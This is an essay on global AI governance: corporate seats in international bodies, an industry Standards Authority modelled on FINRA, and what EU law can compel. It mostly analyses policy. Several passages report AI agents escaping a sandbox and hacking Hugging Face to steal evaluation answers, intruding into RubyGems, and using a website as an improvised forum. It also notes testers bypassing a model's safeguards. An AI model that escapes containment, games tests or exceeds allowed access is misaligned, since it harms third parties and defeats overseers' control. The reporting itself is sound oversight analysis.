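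In *Silicon Sovereigns*, Chesterman (2025), a law professor in Singapore who was principal researcher for the UN's AI advisory body, explains why good intentions may not be enough. Users want limits on AI but have almost no power over the companies, which have the power to limit themselves but no interest in doing so if it reduces their profits. His example is OpenAI, which began in 2015 as a non-profit meant to benefit humanity free from the need to make money, then added a profit-making structure as costs rose. The non-profit's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but he returned within days and the board itself was replaced. One episode proves little about other companies, but it suggests that a delegate on a company's payroll would struggle to put the public first, since even a board set up to do so could not enforce its decision.

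Chesterman writes that bodies like the UN are often ill-suited to direct participation by companies, and often vehemently opposed to it. He counts this among the obstacles to governing AI, and does not conclude that companies should stay out. His remedies include organised pressure from users and breaking up companies that have become too big to regulate.

One World Trust's *Beyond the Paradox*, a direct reply to Bremmer and Suleyman, is also less hostile to companies than a states-only position would require. The Trust accepts their five principles and sees merit in all three of their proposed institutions, but objects to how they apply inclusiveness. It warns that inviting technology companies risks regulatory capture and "could potentially grant them undue influence". It asks for a detailed plan to keep the new bodies independent of both corporations and governments. The request is fair,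 but a good plan would presumably answer the objection without excluding companies.

Companies can also get what they want through governments. In *AI companies have to become democratically accountable*, Beeban Kidron, a member of Britain's House of Lords, describes how this happened with the Council of Europe's treaty on AI and human rights. She writes that the American delegation insisted that signatories should not have to apply the treaty to private companies, except when these act for a public authority. Canada, Israel, Japan and the United Kingdom supported the Americans, while the EU did not. Although states negotiated the treaty, it lets each country decide whether to apply its principles to the rest of the private sector, so companies may still avoid them.

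Governments may not have needed much persuading to help technology companies. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025) argues that governments, especially in the United States and China, have a reason to clear obstacles for companies that add to national power.

This shows that a states-only membership does not keep corporate interests out, but it is a poor argument for giving companies seats, because companies with votes could still lobby. A government also hears from voters, trade unions and other industries, and in a democracy it can lose office. Governments that want to limit corporate influence need rules on lobbying as well as on membership. The World Health Organization's tobacco treaty, for example, requires states to protect their health policies from the tobacco industry.

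### One country with five votes

A body might have ten states and five companies, each with one vote, with four of the companies based in state A and the fifth in state B. If every company votes with its home government, A's side has five of the fifteen votes, or a third, compared with a tenth in a body of states alone. The share of each of the eight states without a company falls from 10% to 6.7%. Together those eight have a bare majority, so they can pass a rule that A and B oppose only if all eight agree. In a body of states alone, any six of them could pass it.

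Shares of the vote understate the change in power, because votes cast as a block are more likely to decide the outcome than the same votes cast separately. The last three rows of the table show how often a side would decide a simple-majority vote, meaning that the result would change if that side switched. The calculation assumes that each side votes yes or no at random and that a company always follows its home state. Political scientists call this measure Banzhaf power.

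| | Ten states | Ten states and five companies |
|---|---|---|
| Votes on A's side | 1 of 10 | 5 of 15 |
| Allied votes A's side needs to pass a rule by simple majority | 5 | 3 |
| Allied votes A's side needs to block a rule that requires two-thirds | 3 | 1 |
| How often A's side decides the outcome | 25% | 85% |
| How often B's side decides the outcome | 25% | 14% |
| How often a state without a company decides the outcome | 25% | 9% |

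State B loses power even though it has a company of its own. A middle-sized country with one promising developer might therefore be better off if no companies had votes.

Real votes are not random, and the result depends heavily on companies siding with their governments. If the four companies in A voted independently, A would have only its own vote out of fifteen, a smaller share than it had before.

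At the Evian summit, American companies and officials wanted much the same thing. Hassabis called for a US-led standards body, and President Trump and his officials discussed an American-led effort to coordinate global AI standards, according to Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026). Arthur Mensch of Mistral was wary, telling reporters that owning and enforcing the standards was the way to "become unassailable in countries other than the United States", as Politico's *West plays nice on AI in bid to shut out China* (2026) reports. Mensch also has a stake, since he competes with the American companies, but a country with no AI developer of its own would have the same reason to worry.

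Companies and their governments also disagree. Days before the summit, Washington suspended foreign access to Anthropic's latest models. Later, before his September lunch with AI executives, Trump threatened frontier developers with the government's "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" if they tried to slow AI development, according to Austin. So an American company might well want to vote against Washington, but it is less clear that it would dare to. A government that can punish a company for its vote has some control over how the company votes.

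Internet governance already includes companies. In 1998, the US government helped set up ICANN, a private non-profit in California, to manage internet names and addresses under a contract with the Commerce Department. Supporters of this "multi-stakeholder" model, in which governments, companies and civil society share the work, say that it spreads power. Carr argues that it mostly reinforces American power, because huge US companies dominate the private sector's role and "aggregate" their government's influence. About 74% of addresses under the original system went to the United States, although China had more than twice as many people online. Part of that gap surely reflects the internet's American origins, and Carr examines interests and agendas, not voting records. Her study makes it plausible that a state could be represented twice in an AI body, by its government and by its companies,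 but it doesn't show how often companies would follow their governments.

A limit of one company per country would reduce the problem. The Evian lunch came close to this for countries outside the United States. Axios' *New global order* (2026) lists heads of AI labs from France, Japan, Germany, Italy and Britain. In the example, A and B would each have two of the twelve votes, and the other eight states would still have one each. Most countries would be in the same position as those eight, because they have no frontier developer to send.

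### Seats that are hard to take back

If the ten states can change the membership by a two-thirds vote, seven of them can admit the five companies. Removing the companies later would take ten of fifteen votes, so if the companies vote to keep their seats, all ten states must agree, including A, which gains most from having them there. A rule that only states vote on membership would avoid this, but the founders would have to adopt it at the start, when they most want the companies to join.

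The UN has already faced a dispute over whether companies that take part in discussions should also help make decisions. In 2021, more than 170 civil society groups wrote to Secretary-General António Guterres to oppose a planned high-level body on digital cooperation. In the letter, Just Net Coalition's *More than 170 Civil Society Groups Worldwide Oppose Plans*, the groups accept that companies and governments may sit as equals on the group that plans the annual Internet Governance Forum, because the forum only hosts discussion. They object to giving companies equal seats on a body with a role in policy. The coalition says that a UN working group had considered and rejected similar powers for the forum, and that the idea then returned through an informal process led by the Secretary-General's office.

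The coalition was also worried by a hint of "pay to play" in one proposal for the body, which suggested that senior people with a seat would have "a bigger incentive" to fund the forum's secretariat, though they would not be required to. A body that relied on its members' donations would find it harder to remove them, whatever its voting rules. The coalition's letter shows that people were trying to extend the companies' role, but not that such attempts usually succeed.

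Some observers saw a similar shift at Evian. The Policy Center for the New South, a Moroccan think tank, described the executives' presence as "a new seat at the table" and argued that leaders no longer treated frontier developers merely as technical advisers. In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, Finlay (2026) called the summit a conversation "between the powerful and the more powerful" and preferred the UN's Scientific Panel, whose mandate came from all member states. Finlay herself runs the Partnership on AI, which *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Tallberg, Erman, Furendal and colleagues, 2023) describes as led by technology companies.

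The G7's history suggests that inviting companies to one summit does not give them a standing right to attend. Kirton (2026), in *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance*, notes that Evian was only the second summit in 52 years at which leaders held a formal session with business representatives. The first was with internet executives at Deauville, France, in 2011, fifteen years earlier. A summit invitation lapses unless a host renews it, but a seat written into a treaty lasts until members agree to remove it. The argument about precedent is therefore convincing for a founding treaty and weak for summits.

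### Rules that nobody can apply

Governments on their own might write rules that engineers cannot carry out. Kirton, who welcomed the Evian session, writes that no G7 leader is an expert on AI and that all have minimal knowledge of recent developments. Erdélyi and Goldsmith (2020) write in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* that regulators of complex fields usually lack the expertise and resources to work alone. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) adds that rules made by a single kind of participant would lose effectiveness and public trust, but it also warns that large technology companies could capture the process.

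These are good reasons to consult companies, but they do not show that companies need a vote. Erdélyi and Goldsmith proposed an intergovernmental organisation in which experts from industry and universities would support policymakers. Aviation works in a similar way. Governments founded the International Civil Aviation Organization in 1944, and Finlay says its common rules contributed to a dramatic fall in accident rates. States can write workable technical rules when they get good advice. But AI changes faster than aircraft do, so the advice would have to come more often and from people closer to the work.

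Applying a rule to AI is harder than writing it, because companies control the systems. Chesterman notes that in the UN's Global Digital Compact of 2024, states committed to making their digital laws comply with international law, but merely "call[ed] on" technology companies to respect human rights. That call looks like the kind of rule a body of states alone might produce, with no effect on the people who build AI.

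Yet governments chose that wording. They could have promised to bind companies through national law, and giving companies a vote would hardly have made the text stricter. Chesterman also observes that the companies are based in only a few jurisdictions, so a few governments could do most of the enforcing if they were willing. In January 2025, the Biden administration placed controls on the weights of some advanced models, which are the numbers, set during training, that make a model work. The Trump administration declined to enforce the rule. A states-only body would be seriously weakened if the companies' main home state refused to apply its rules, but giving companies votes would not make that government enforce them.

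### A seat without a vote

The legitimacy argument would mostly not apply if companies could speak but not vote, since nobody needs a public mandate to give an opinion. Erman and Furendal think companies could even be "agents of democracy", strengthening values such as transparency and accountability without deciding for others, provided they are not just trying to improve their image. The argument would still partly apply if companies could put items on the agenda, because choosing which questions a body considers is also a form of power. Erman and Furendal say debates about AI governance tend to overlook this form of power.

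Double representation would no longer distort the count, though in the example A's side would still have five of the fifteen speakers. This matters little where states vote, but more where they decide by consensus and the discussion settles the outcome. Carr's criticism of internet governance is largely about this kind of influence, through control of the agenda and the terms of debate.

The precedent argument would be weaker, because seven of the ten states could then remove the companies, and the companies would have no say. It would still hold, because a member that already attends every meeting is well placed to ask for voting rights, and the civil society groups that wrote to the UN feared this kind of gradual expansion.

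If companies were members without votes, the objection about conflict of interest would hold up best. A company would no longer judge its own case, but it could read drafts about itself and its rivals, hear which governments were wavering and lobby them before they voted. The Council of Europe's AI treaty showed that influence does not require a vote. The United States is only an observer at the Council, yet it secured the exemption for private companies, partly because the other governments wanted it to join the treaty. A frontier developer whose cooperation governments wanted could bargain in the same way.

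## The case for a body founded and run by the companies

Developers can lobby a body of states, but they must accept what the states decide. Some people in the industry would instead have companies found the body, write its first rules and pay its staff, with governments supervising it or joining later. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly planning a self-regulatory body of this kind, which an industry founds or funds to set and enforce rules for its own members.

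### From Hassabis's proposal to the Standards Authority

The plan dates from July 2026, when Hassabis asked the United States to create a standards body for frontier models in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Its rules would cover models that scored above set thresholds on benchmarks that the body chose and updated. At first, developers would voluntarily submit these models up to 30 days before release. The body would test whether a model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, showed signs of deception, or tried to get around its safeguards. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before deployment in the US market.

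Industry would pay most of the cost, federal agencies would oversee the work, and the board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers. Companies would help design the first tests, but the body would later write its own and keep them secret so that developers could not train their models to pass them. Hassabis added that the body could coordinate a slowdown among developers if the situation became serious enough.

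Demis Hassabis wanted the body running within months, ideally before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) reports that his competitor Dario Amodei of Anthropic instead preferred a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, with the power from its first day to block a release. Sam Altman of OpenAI, another competitor, looked to the IAEA as a model.

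That same month, the Trump administration considered a version of Hassabis's idea, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). 华尔街见闻's *美国考虑设立类似FINRA的监管机构，来审查顶尖AI模型* reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped draft it and that the new regulator would have answered to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal agency that oversees financial markets. In early August, officials met the leading developers at the White House and announced a voluntary framework for frontier models. Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that smaller developers were unhappy with the framework.

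The White House drafted an executive order to create a public-private regulator, but the order stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed new rules, according to 李 in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. Officials told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three were already talking before Amodei publicly called for coordination on 12 September. OpenAI confirmed the joint work three days later, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

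On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027. The body's tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). It does not appear to have launched by early December 2026.

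### What the Authority would do

The Authority would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety and security incidents, and it would certify outside auditors. It would also spell out how developers should carry out the safety promises they have already made. This could be useful because the Paris Call and similar texts leave much to the signatories' judgement.

The working group has not decided whether the Authority should run tests itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tests some models, but some members of the group doubt that the Center has the resources for the job, 李 reports. Membership is also undecided. The Authority would choose the benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation, but Meta and many developers of open models are not expected to be among the first members. Nobody has said what would happen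 to a company that failed a test or refused to take one.

People under discussion to lead it include Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's former science adviser. The group has also considered Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano as scientific advisers, though it had not yet approached everyone on its list. Barnes and Christiano know the subject well, but each would have a conflict of interest. Barnes runs METR, an evaluator that might want the Authority's certificate, and Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

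### How FINRA makes brokers comply

The model for Hassabis and the three companies was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American brokers. FINRA is a private non-profit, funded by its members' fees, that writes and enforces rules, licenses brokers' staff, watches trading for manipulation and resolves disputes (Constellation Research, *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?*, 2026). Membership is compulsory in practice, because federal law requires almost any firm that trades securities for the public to join a registered association, and FINRA is the only one.

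FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, can fine, suspend or expel a member, and an expelled firm can no longer do business with the public. In 2021 it fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million, partly for giving customers misleading information. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must approve most of FINRA's rules, inspects its work and can overturn its penalties. After the SEC's review, a broker can go to court. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling one brokerage before the SEC had reviewed the decision.

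The table compares FINRA with Hassabis's proposal and with what is known of the Authority.

| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | Standards Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must take part | Nearly all firms that trade securities for the public | Nobody at first; later, anyone deploying a frontier model in the US | Nobody |
| Who pays | Members, through fees | Mostly industry | Presumably the founders |
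| Penalty for breaking a rule | Fine, suspension or expulsion | Eventually, no access to the US market | None announced |
| Public supervisor | SEC | Federal government | None |

The Authority is therefore private like FINRA but lacks the legal powers that make FINRA work. A broker that dislikes a FINRA rule must weigh obeying it against losing its whole business. A developer that left the Authority would lose some of its reputation and perhaps a few cautious customers. Google has also proposed a Federal AI Regulation Organization, whose name implies the federal role that the Authority lacks.

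Private rules on AI can still be under public supervision. The Long-Term Stock Exchange, a small American exchange, has filed proposed AI safety standards with the SEC. The standards would require companies' AI risk policies and safeguards to be independently examined each year, with public reports, according to Traders Magazine's *Long-Term Stock Exchange Files Proposed AI Safety Standards With The SEC* (2026). The drawback is that an exchange can set conditions only for the companies that list on it.

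### Why let the companies start

Speed is the most obvious reason. President Eisenhower proposed an international atomic agency in December 1953, and the IAEA opened in 1957. The three AI companies hope to have a working organisation well under a year after Hassabis's proposal. They can move this fast partly because the organisation would have no powers that require a law or a treaty, so the comparison overstates their advantage. Still, a common format for incident reports would be useful even if nobody could enforce it, and there is no reason to wait four years for one.

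The body could also afford expertise that governments struggle to hire. Hassabis wants such a body to use industry money to attract leading researchers and buy computing power for large-scale tests. A government could raise the same money through a levy on developers, as many regulators do, but a levy needs legislation.

A private standard-setter could also outlast a hostile administration. Gadinis (2026), a law professor at Berkeley, argues in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* that since a Supreme Court decision in June 2026, every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answers to the White House. A federal AI regulator would then be only as strict as the president wanted, and President Trump has dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes". Gadinis does not want the companies to run the standard-setter, though. He wants a written standard and independent auditors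 to check that each developer follows it, because at present nobody outside a company verifies that its internal safety process took place.

His argument also suggests how a private standard could gain some force without a new federal regulator. California already requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and to report serious incidents within 15 days. In September it registered inspectors, but Gadinis points out that they have no common standard to inspect against. If the companies wrote a good one through the Authority, a state, an insurer or a large customer could adopt it and impose the penalties. This is probably the best case for the Authority, and it depends on the standard being strict enough to be worth adopting.

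### Objections from financial regulation and from rivals

Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, accepts that a self-regulatory body could be one piece of AI regulation but "never the entire thing". He worries about a system that benefits a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense. Hassabis could agree with most of this, since he asked for federal oversight and eventually for compulsory tests. The Authority has neither, so the objection applies much more strongly to it.

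In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubts that the industry should police itself at all. He agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic is winning the race Amodei wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. Even sincere leaders would have this conflict of interest. Competitors also complain that the founding companies could write rules to suit themselves. Aidan Gomez of the Canadian developer Cohere accused the large American companies of forming a "cartel", and in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request for an exemption from competition law a ruse.

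A private body might also delay public rules by giving politicians a reason to wait. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum, an earlier industry group that the same three companies founded with Microsoft, told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by setting up a new institution. The concern is plausible because the White House has already asked the companies to act first.

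The founders can reply that they still want laws. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) said that some of the coordination it proposed would need government support. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) went further and outlined legislation with compulsory risk assessments, audits, evaluators working inside each company and limits on the speed of development. This second essay is good evidence that one founder considers voluntary standards insufficient, but a reluctant government could still treat them as sufficient.

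### What made nuclear operators comply

Nuclear power companies have been checking one another for much longer. American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after a reactor partly melted down at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes engineers from other utilities. The team watches the staff at work and reviews the plant's records, and INPO grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5. The reports are confidential.

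A typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and fewer than one a year by the late 1990s. Over roughly the same period, reactors' output rose from 56% to 88% of the maximum possible. INPO was not solely responsible for these improvements, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, also tightened its rules after the accident, and owners earn more from a plant that runs without interruption.

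*Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by the political scientist Joseph Rees, examines why utilities listened to INPO. As the title suggests, much of the reason was that another accident anywhere could have turned the public against every plant in the country. INPO also presented the grades at a yearly meeting of chief executives, where nobody wanted the lowest one. The utilities' mutual insurer required INPO membership and considered the grades when setting premiums, and the federal regulator could close a plant.

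The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how much that last power mattered. INPO had criticised its management for years with little effect. In March 1987 the regulator ordered the plant to shut down after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then sent the owner's board a damning letter, and the company's chairman and president left within months. Peer pressure helped to remove them, but only once the regulator had closed the plant. INPO and the regulator together still didn't catch everything. At Davis-Besse in Ohio in 2002, workers discovered that acid had eaten through the reactor's thick steel lid to its thin inner lining.

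AI developers may share some of the utilities' fear of a common disaster. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, Amodei wrote that every frontier company should act as if the incident had happened to it. But the Authority would have no mutual insurer and no regulator that could shut a developer down on safety grounds. American utilities in 1979 also mostly served separate regions, so an operator could show its weaknesses to a visiting engineer without losing customers to the engineer's employer. Google might lose customers to OpenAI if it showed its weaknesses to an OpenAI engineer.

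### Standing outside the United States

A body with three American founders would have difficulty winning trust abroad. Stan reports that on 22 September, two days before news of the Authority's plans came out, 21 countries and the EU called for international oversight of frontier AI. European governments had also just seen Washington cut off foreign access to Anthropic's models, so they have reason to doubt that an American organisation could act independently of its government. PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026) reports that Amodei urged the G7 leaders at Evian to leave China out of their cooperation, which would give China even less reason to accept the body's certificates.

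Private rules have spread internationally before. Gadinis describes how accountants' professional bodies set up a committee in London in 1973 to write international accounting standards. For about 25 years the committee was what he calls "a club". The SEC then refused to recognise its standards unless the committee changed. In 2001 the founders handed control to a board whose members worked full-time, cut their ties with their firms and drew salaries from a separate foundation. Securities regulators gained a veto over appointments in 2009. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the standards, although the United States never adopted them for its own companies.

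This precedent is much more encouraging for a private standard-setter than for a company-run one. The accountants came from several countries at the start, and their rules spread widely only after they gave up control. The change took 28 years, a long time in AI, but the Authority's founders could copy the final arrangement from the first day if they were willing.

After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, nuclear operators from both sides of the Cold War founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators in Moscow in 1989. Nearly every operator of a commercial nuclear plant now belongs to it, but no world regulator backs it. Tokyo Electric Power was a member when three of its reactors melted down at Fukushima in 2011, after a tsunami for which the plant was unprepared. The association's reviews had concentrated on daily operations, and its members extended them to emergency planning and some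 aspects of plant design only after the accident.

So an industry body can bring in companies from rival countries if it limits itself to reviews and advice. Government recognition is harder to win, and governments can use it as leverage. If they joined the Authority later, they would enter under rules that three companies had written. The EU, whose market the founders can hardly ignore, could instead refuse to rely on the Authority's tests until the founders gave up control of its board, much as the SEC did with the accountants.

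## Whether governments can get the information without offering seats

EU officials would have to know enough about the models to judge whether the Authority's tests were any good before accepting or refusing them. Advocates of company seats say only the companies can supply that knowledge. If governments can get it through the law, their own testing or inspections, they have much less reason to offer companies a vote in return.

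### What a body needs to know and who knows it

| What the body needs to know | Who knows first | Who else could find out |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities: what a model can do, including with its safeguards off | The developer's testers | Outside evaluators with access to the model |
| Training plans: which model comes next, how large and when | The developer's managers | Chip suppliers and data centre owners, in part |
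| Incidents: what a model did and how long it took anyone to notice | Usually the developer | The victim, or security researchers |
| Security failures: stolen models, or weak barriers around a model under test | The developer's security staff | Sometimes intelligence agencies |

The victim of an AI security incident may disclose it before the developer does. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in to its systems on 16 July 2026, five days before OpenAI said that its agents were responsible. According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), OpenAI had switched off its models' safety filters to measure their hacking ability and confined them to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without internet access. The agents escaped through a previously unknown software flaw and hacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test.

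Hugging Face could see the attack but not what had led to it. Arnold and Llerena list what outsiders still needed to know, including how hard the sandbox was to escape, what the instructions had encouraged, how long OpenAI took to notice, and whether anything similar had happened before. Only OpenAI could answer most of these questions. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) points out that companies now decide how, when and what to report after such events.

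In September, outside researchers answered the question about earlier incidents by revealing that OpenAI's agents had also got into RubyGems, a public library of software, in May. According to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026), RubyGems suspended new registrations for four days that month and removed more than 500 malicious files. OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used the site but said they were doing "harmless tasks".

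### Advice from a company that wants laxer rules

A government could ask the companies for the information. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, built the standard model of how much a decision-maker should believe an adviser. The adviser knows something the decision-maker doesn't and sends a message, and the decision-maker then chooses an action that affects them both. In the basic version, the adviser faces no direct penalty for any message, and nobody can check whether it is true.

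Suppose a model's true risk is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and only the company knows the value. The regulator wants a rule exactly as strict as the risk, so a risk of 0.6 calls for a strictness of 0.6. The company wants every rule to be 0.1 less strict than that. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the actual rule and the one it wants.

An exact report would not be credible. If the regulator believed every number, a company with a risk of 0.6 would report 0.5 and get the rule it wanted. The regulator could add 0.1 to each report, but the company would then subtract 0.2, and both would keep adjusting until the regulator could learn nothing from the reports.

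A vague report can be credible, though. If the company reports only whether its risk is below or above 0.7, the regulator sets the strictness at the middle of the reported range, either 0.35 or 0.85. A company whose risk is exactly 0.7 wants a rule of 0.6, which is equally far from both, so it has no reason to prefer either report. A company with a lower risk prefers 0.35 and one with a higher risk prefers 0.85, so both tell the truth. A dividing line at 0.5 would fail, because a company with a risk of 0.55 would claim to be below it.

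Three ranges are credible only if the bias is below about 0.083. At a bias of 0.25 or more, even two ranges are not credible, so the regulator learns nothing. The table shows the regulator's expected squared error when the bias is 0.1.

| How the rule is set | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| The regulator knows nothing and always chooses 0.5 | 0.083 |
| The regulator relies on the company's word | 0.031 |
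| The company sets the rule itself | 0.010 |
| The regulator measures the risk exactly | 0 |

Asking companies for information is worthwhile, but giving them seats would not make their answers more reliable. Their delegates would still work for them, want laxer rules and have reason to slant their answers.

The third row is a better argument for company power than the ones its advocates usually make. When the company's bias is small, the regulator gets a better result by letting the company write the rule than by asking its advice, because the company uses everything it knows and misses by only 0.1. But at a bias of 0.3 the squared error would be 0.09, which is worse than if the regulator decided with no information. Nobody has measured the bias of an AI company, and the company has an incentive to understate it. One vote among many would also give the company only a small part of the decision,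 so the regulator would still depend on what the company told it.

A regulator can learn more if companies' submissions are checked. Suppose a company may stay silent but cannot lie, because an auditor verifies whatever it submits. The regulator can then treat silence as a sign of high risk. To avoid suspicion, the safest company proves that it is safe, then the next safest does the same, and so on until only the riskiest has nothing to gain by disclosing its risk. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each worked this out in 1981. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* studies a case between their models and Crawford and Sobel's, in which a company can lie but faces a penalty for doing so, such as a fine.

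The worked example is much simpler than reality. The company advises the regulator only once, whereas a real developer deals with the same regulators repeatedly and can lose their trust. It is also the only adviser, although in practice rivals with opposed interests might correct one another. The example also assumes that the regulator knows how biased the company is and that the company knows the risk exactly, but real developers are often unsure what their models can do.

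Companies can also choose not to gather the information. *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition* (2018) examines why an adviser would acquire information that it would rather withhold. Arnold and Llerena see the same problem in disclosure laws. If only a risk assessment triggers the duty to report, and the law sets no minimum for the assessment, a company has a reason to skip it or do it badly. Disclosure laws therefore also need to require testing.

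### What European law can compel

The EU has both duties on paper. Article 55 of its AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to test the models, including by attacking them, to reduce the risks they find, to secure the models, and to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Under Article 91, the European Commission can demand a provider's documentation and any other information it needs to judge compliance. If that is not enough, Article 92 allows the Commission's AI Office to evaluate the model, with access that can extend to source code, and the Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

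Under Article 101, a provider that refuses to supply information, or supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The law thus makes false reports expensive and gives the regulator a way to catch them, in line with the recommendations drawn from the model.

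These powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Soares's *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026) reports that the requests covered how providers secure their models, allow independent testing and monitor models after release. OpenAI and Anthropic received requests about incidents in which their models had broken into other organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), relaying Euronews, reports that the Office had judged the documents the two companies volunteered insufficient. This is good evidence that voluntary disclosure fell short, but not yet that compulsion works better, because the Act keeps the companies' answers confidential.

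The AI Office may struggle to use its powers. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the Office needed more resources, expertise and political backing.

It is also unclear how far the law covers models still in testing, like those involved in the Hugging Face incident. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The Commission told Soares that providers' duties nevertheless apply from the start of a model's main training run until the model is retired. That reading is easiest to defend for a model the developer later releases. A developer that kept its best model for internal use could plausibly argue that the Act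 did not apply.

The duty to report incidents is vague too. OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face break-in but filed no report on RubyGems, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. It also did not report an incident in which its agents used a German-language website as an improvised discussion forum. Euractiv notes that the Act does not make clear how serious an incident must be before it has to be reported. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

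American state laws require companies to report less. California, New York and Illinois use the same definitions for four kinds of reportable incident, three of which involve actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth covers a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena think the Hugging Face break-in arguably met none of these definitions. Even if an incident were reportable, the company would have to provide little more than a date and a short summary.

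An international body would have to rely on its members to use powers like these and pass on the results. The EU can share confidential information with countries that sign a suitable agreement, while some American state laws restrict sharing. A treaty could commit its members to collect the same facts in the same form, but it could not help much if the United States stayed out and American companies withheld their models from other markets. Voluntary cooperation might then be the only source of information, and governments would have a stronger reason to offer companies something in exchange, though not necessarily a vote.

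### Government testers and whistleblowers

Government testers can measure some risks without relying on the company's own claims. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, access to major new models before and after release. That autumn, the American institute and its British counterpart jointly tested a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic provided without receiving a seat on any governing body. They found that publicly known tricks could get around most of the safeguards they tried.

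The terms of access matter as much as access itself. Testers need enough time, a version of the model without safeguards to see its full capabilities, and the right to publish unfavorable findings. Under a voluntary agreement, the developer can refuse any of these. An institute that publishes a harsh report may also worry about losing access to the next model. Ho and colleagues, some of whom worked for leading developers, expected even an international safety research project to struggle to get adequate access to models.

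Tests also reveal nothing about a company's plans or about an accident it has kept quiet, but employees may know about both. In August the AI Office opened a confidential channel for people who work with AI providers, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. Whistleblowers do not share all of their employer's interests, so they can report information that the company would never volunteer. But they must be willing to risk their careers, and they may have seen only part of what happened. A tip is probably most useful for helping the regulator decide which documents to demand.

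### How chemical companies helped design their own inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention, concluded in 1992, sends international inspectors into private factories because many ingredients of chemical weapons also have peaceful uses. Thiodiglycol, for instance, goes into both ink and mustard gas. The Office of Technology Assessment's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993) reported to the US Congress that earlier arms control treaties had little direct effect on private industry.

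Chemical companies feared that inspectors would take their trade secrets. Trapp (2012), in *Civil Society, Chemical Industry and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, recounts how industry experts and the negotiators spent years working on the problem. From 1974, Pugwash, a scientists' disarmament movement, ran workshops where officials and experts could discuss questions not yet ready for formal talks. Participants visited chemical plants in West Germany, Sweden and the United States in the late 1970s, and in the Netherlands and East Germany in the 1980s. At a conference in Canberra in 1989, the world's chemical industry declared its full support for a ban on chemical weapons.

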